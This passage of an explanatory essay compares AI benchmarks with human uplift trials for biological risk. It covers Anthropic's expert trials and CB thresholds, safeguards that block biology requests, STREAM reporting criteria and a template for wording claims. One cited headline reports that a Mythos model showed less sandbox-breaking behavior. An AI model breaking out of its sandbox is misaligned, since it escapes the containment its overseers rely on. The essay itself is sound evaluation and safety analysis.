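| Fallback | None | Weaker model, never used | Weaker model | Only if classifiers flag repair questions | Only if classifiers flag repair questions |
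| Serving | Developer's service | Developer's service | Another provider | Yes | Yes, starting with a comparison of answers |
| Users and requests | Complete written questions | Amateurs with a broken lawnmower | Customers with lawnmowers or chainsaws | Yes, with customers' questions | Yes, for chainsaws |
| Signs of a test | Exam format | Ordinary messages | Ordinary messages | Unlikely to matter for repair advice | No |

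The shop can check most of the exam column by running the same 200 questions through the complete tablet setup. Suppose the score falls from 90% to 84%. Only the original setup gets 16 of the questions right, and only the tablet gets another four right. The 95% interval for the drop is about 2 to 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Next, the shop can change one layer at a time to find the cause. If removing the instruction to promote the shop's parts brings the score back to 89%, that instruction probably caused most of the drop. The effects of separate changes may not add up to the total drop, because one layer can alter the effect of another, as the harness did with Astra's reasoning budget.

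Before relying on the trial's result, the shop should check the new provider. As with a new release, it can send the participants' first messages to both services and have mechanics compare the advice blind. If the advice is equally good and the shop has removed the promotional instruction, it has good reason to expect a similar uplift for amateurs with lawnmowers. It needs a new trial in which people repair chainsaws to claim the same benefit for chainsaws.

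## Choosing the tests and wording the claim

The shop could answer most of its questions about the tablet by rerunning an exam, but it needed a trial before promising anything about chainsaws. Other decisions divide similarly. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, so they suit screening new models and tracking change. For example, Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test to show that Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring well above them within a year. Trials are too slow for that, but they provide the best evidence for claims about people.

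| Decision | Evidence to start with | When to go further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a model for work done entirely on a computer | A benchmark of that work | The leading scores are too close to separate |
| Accept an update to a model | The same items run on both versions | Answers change in ways that users would notice |
| Decide whether a new model needs closer safety testing | A benchmark with a threshold set in advance | The model passes the threshold |
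| Advertise that a product helps customers | A randomized trial with similar customers | The model or the customers change |
| Claim that a model gives attackers little help | A low score after strong elicitation | The score is high, so only a trial with people could support the claim |

### Costs and timing

A trial does not always cost more than a benchmark. Luca Righetti, who helped set up the laboratory trial of novices, reports in a post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, which covers biology research skills, $2.9 million. Righetti calls these costs comparable, although the trial cost almost five times as much as the virology test.

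A benchmark also has to be developed and paid for only once, and anyone can then run later models on it. But Righetti points out that models now outscore experts on most of these benchmarks within months, and then someone has to pay for a harder test.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The laboratory trial's sessions ran for eight weeks, during which companies launched four new frontier models. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can organise such studies holds trials back more than money does. He also expects it to be easy to add another model to a trial, since most of the costs are fixed. But splitting the trial's 153 participants into three groups instead of two would leave 51 in each, so adding a model usually requires more participants.

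### Running trials twice a year

Righetti proposes to keep testing every release with benchmarks and to run in-depth trials perhaps twice a year. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still indicate what people can do with a model.

This assumes that a company can reverse a release, as Righetti acknowledges. If a trial finds that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, but it can't do that once people have downloaded the weights. Even a company that keeps the model on its own servers can't take back help the model has already given, so a few months of extra risk are tolerable only if misuse is unlikely.

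The evidence would also often be out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results were published in February 2026. If a new trial ended every six months and its results took as long to publish, the latest published result would describe models up to a year old.

A few trials also can't calibrate a benchmark precisely. After two years there would be four pairs, each with a benchmark score and a measured uplift. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 with four pairs, or 0.81 with six. Each uplift figure would be uncertain too. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If AI raised novices' success rate from 6.6% to 21.6% in a trial with 76 people per group, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 4 to 26 points.

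Regular trials would still be worth running because even one can expose a large forecasting error. In one trial, about 5% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, while experts and forecasters had expected 27%. Trials twice a year could reveal more errors of that size, but we couldn't use them to calculate how many more novices would succeed if a benchmark score rose by five points.

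### Anthropic's trials with experts

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

Anthropic doesn't run a human trial for every model. Its system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, from June and July 2026, list automated biological evaluations but no uplift trial. It has mainly reserved trials for models that advance the frontier.

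To test Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. Nobody carried the procedures out. Ten people used the model and 11 had only the internet, and both groups had four days. The average mark with the model was 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the control group's. Anthropic had registered in advance that either an uplift of more than 2 times or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, would be an important signal. The group with the model averaged 5.8 critical failures, so the result met neither threshold.

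With about ten people per group, the trial can't distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2. A ratio is also a poor threshold for a mark with a maximum of 1, because no model could double the mark of a control group that averaged more than 0.5. The published figures imply that the control group in this trial averaged about 0.34, so the gain was 0.33. In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4, the gain was about 0.22 and the ratio was 1.82. The gain grew by half between the two trials, but the ratio hardly moved because the newer control group had four days instead of two and did better.

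Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It included 28 people and five runs in which the model worked without a human, so the combined total of 33 is not the number of participants.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures (of 18) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

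Six more people had only the internet, and their procedures were significantly worse than those written with Mythos Preview. The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, although five runs are too few to show that the biologists added nothing. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the Opus 4.5 group, perhaps because it had three days instead of four, or by chance.

This time Anthropic set the threshold at fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which missed that threshold but would have met the earlier one of 4.5. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the threshold, and a stricter one makes sense because a single critical failure would ruin the procedure. But changing the threshold between trials makes it harder for readers to tell whether a model is still safely below the level that worried the company before.

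In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed.

Because these trials took longer, Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint without safety training. It ran automated tests on several checkpoints and used the scores to argue that the earlier one was about as capable as the released model in the relevant areas. This is a sensible use of benchmarks, though similar scores don't guarantee similar uplift.

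### How Anthropic decides whether a model crosses a threshold

Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1% for experts, so the score couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether it had, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 because experts found it weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

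The June 2026 system card, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, calls the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

That fits a literal reading of the old definition of CB-2, which covered models that could "significantly help" such attackers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic had already written in April that many models met the old wording if it was taken literally, and that it would probably revise the policy. The new wording is closer to what the company fears most, but a model can now provide substantial uplift without crossing the threshold. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities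 but fell short of CB-2.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 reaches the same conclusion about CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. On one task, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 thought so on another. These are estimates, not comparisons with people who lacked the model, and the software developers METR studied were badly wrong about how much AI had helped them.

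The decision not to trigger CB-2 seems right to thezvi, who still asks what higher number would have triggered it. Without an answer, readers can't tell how close the model came. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion for that model, but objects that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological assessment.

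### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Less evidence is available about human trials at other companies. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers as of July 2025. Only Anthropic's entry describes a trial, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are "None". But OpenAI had published a trial with GPT-4 in January 2024, involving 50 biology experts and 50 students, so its "None" does not mean that it had never run one.

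OpenAI's more recent biological tests include Bio-Probe and BioBasicsBench, neither of which measures uplift. An entry from July 2025 is too old to establish what Google DeepMind does now.

### Acting before anyone has measured uplift

Once a model beats experts on the available benchmarks, a developer can add safeguards immediately or wait for a trial to show that the model gives people a dangerous ability. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold.

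Righetti supports developing safeguards early because they can take months to build. A company that starts only after a worrying trial result would have to delay its next release or leave people exposed until the safeguards are ready. Trials may also underestimate the danger if participants are slower than real attackers to learn how to use a model.

The case for waiting is that high scores have poorly predicted what novices can do, while safeguards burden everyone. thezvi estimated that Fable 5's classifiers interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Many of the people affected are presumably doing useful medical research. If beating experts is enough to trigger safeguards, every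 later model will trigger them too, whether or not it helps anyone do harm.

A trial can settle this disagreement only if it is large enough. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model doubles novices' success rate. A trial the size of the laboratory study would detect a doubling about 39% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a doubling falls only to:

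(0.10 × 0.61) / (0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 6.7%

A trial with about 350 people per group would detect a doubling 90% of the time, and if it didn't detect one, the chance of a doubling would fall to 1.2%. If the harm from a doubling would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent all of it, they are worth having whenever the chance of a doubling is above 2%. A negative result from the larger trial could therefore justify removing the safeguards, but one from the smaller trial couldn't.

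For severe harms, this favours acting early, provided that the company keeps trying to make its safeguards less intrusive, which it can do without a trial. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the newer safeguards are equally robust. The case for early action is stronger for a model with downloadable weights.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

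Outsiders can judge such decisions only if developers publish enough about their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks.

| Category | What a model report should include |
| --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat each test concerns, the scores that would establish the ability or rule it out, and an example question |
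| Construction and grading | The number and format of questions, how the authors made and checked the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group was, how it scored and how its test differed, or why there was no such group |
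| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts for future models, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The information has to be in the report itself, so a link to the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. Developers can leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

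STREAM's example of a threshold is useful because it treats high and low scores differently. In the example, a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices on an easy multiple-choice test, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has this ability and would lead to further tests. Anthropic would answer thezvi's question if it stated its CB-2 threshold this clearly.

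The standard measures the quality of reporting, not test quality or model safety, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a badly designed benchmark.

### A form for the claim

A press release or news story has no room for 28 criteria, but a claim about a model should still include nine things: the version, harness, safeguards, task, population, comparison, estimate with its interval, date, and what the evaluators didn't test. One way to arrange them is:

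> In [date], [evaluators] tested [model version] in [harness], with [safeguards]. [Population] did [task], and the evaluators compared the results with [alternative]. The result was [estimate and interval]. The evaluators did not test [gaps].

For a benchmark, the population is the model alone. Some developers already give part of this information. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, states below the scores that Fable 5.2 was tested with safeguards on and at the highest available effort unless otherwise stated.

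Consider the claim that "o3 is better than 94% of virologists". Righetti words the finding more carefully, limiting it to troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, but the short version is easy to repeat. A better one would be:

In early 2025, a team mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety gave OpenAI's o3 a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions. On its own, o3 answered 43.8% correctly (95% interval about 38% to 49%). Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, and o3 outscored 94% of them on the same questions. The team did not test whether anyone could use o3's answers in a laboratory.

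Anyone publishing this should add o3's exact version, prompts, tools and safeguards, or state that they are unknown.

Trial results can be overstated in the reassuring direction, as in "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory". In the same form, the claim becomes:

Between June and August 2025, Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, including o3. After four hours of training, participants could switch freely between the models, which ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed three core laboratory tasks, a difference of −1 percentage point (95% interval about −9 to +6). The trial did not test experienced biologists, models from 2026 or the work of setting up a laboratory.

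A one-sentence headline could read, "Novices with AI completed the laboratory tasks no more often than novices with the internet, but the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit."
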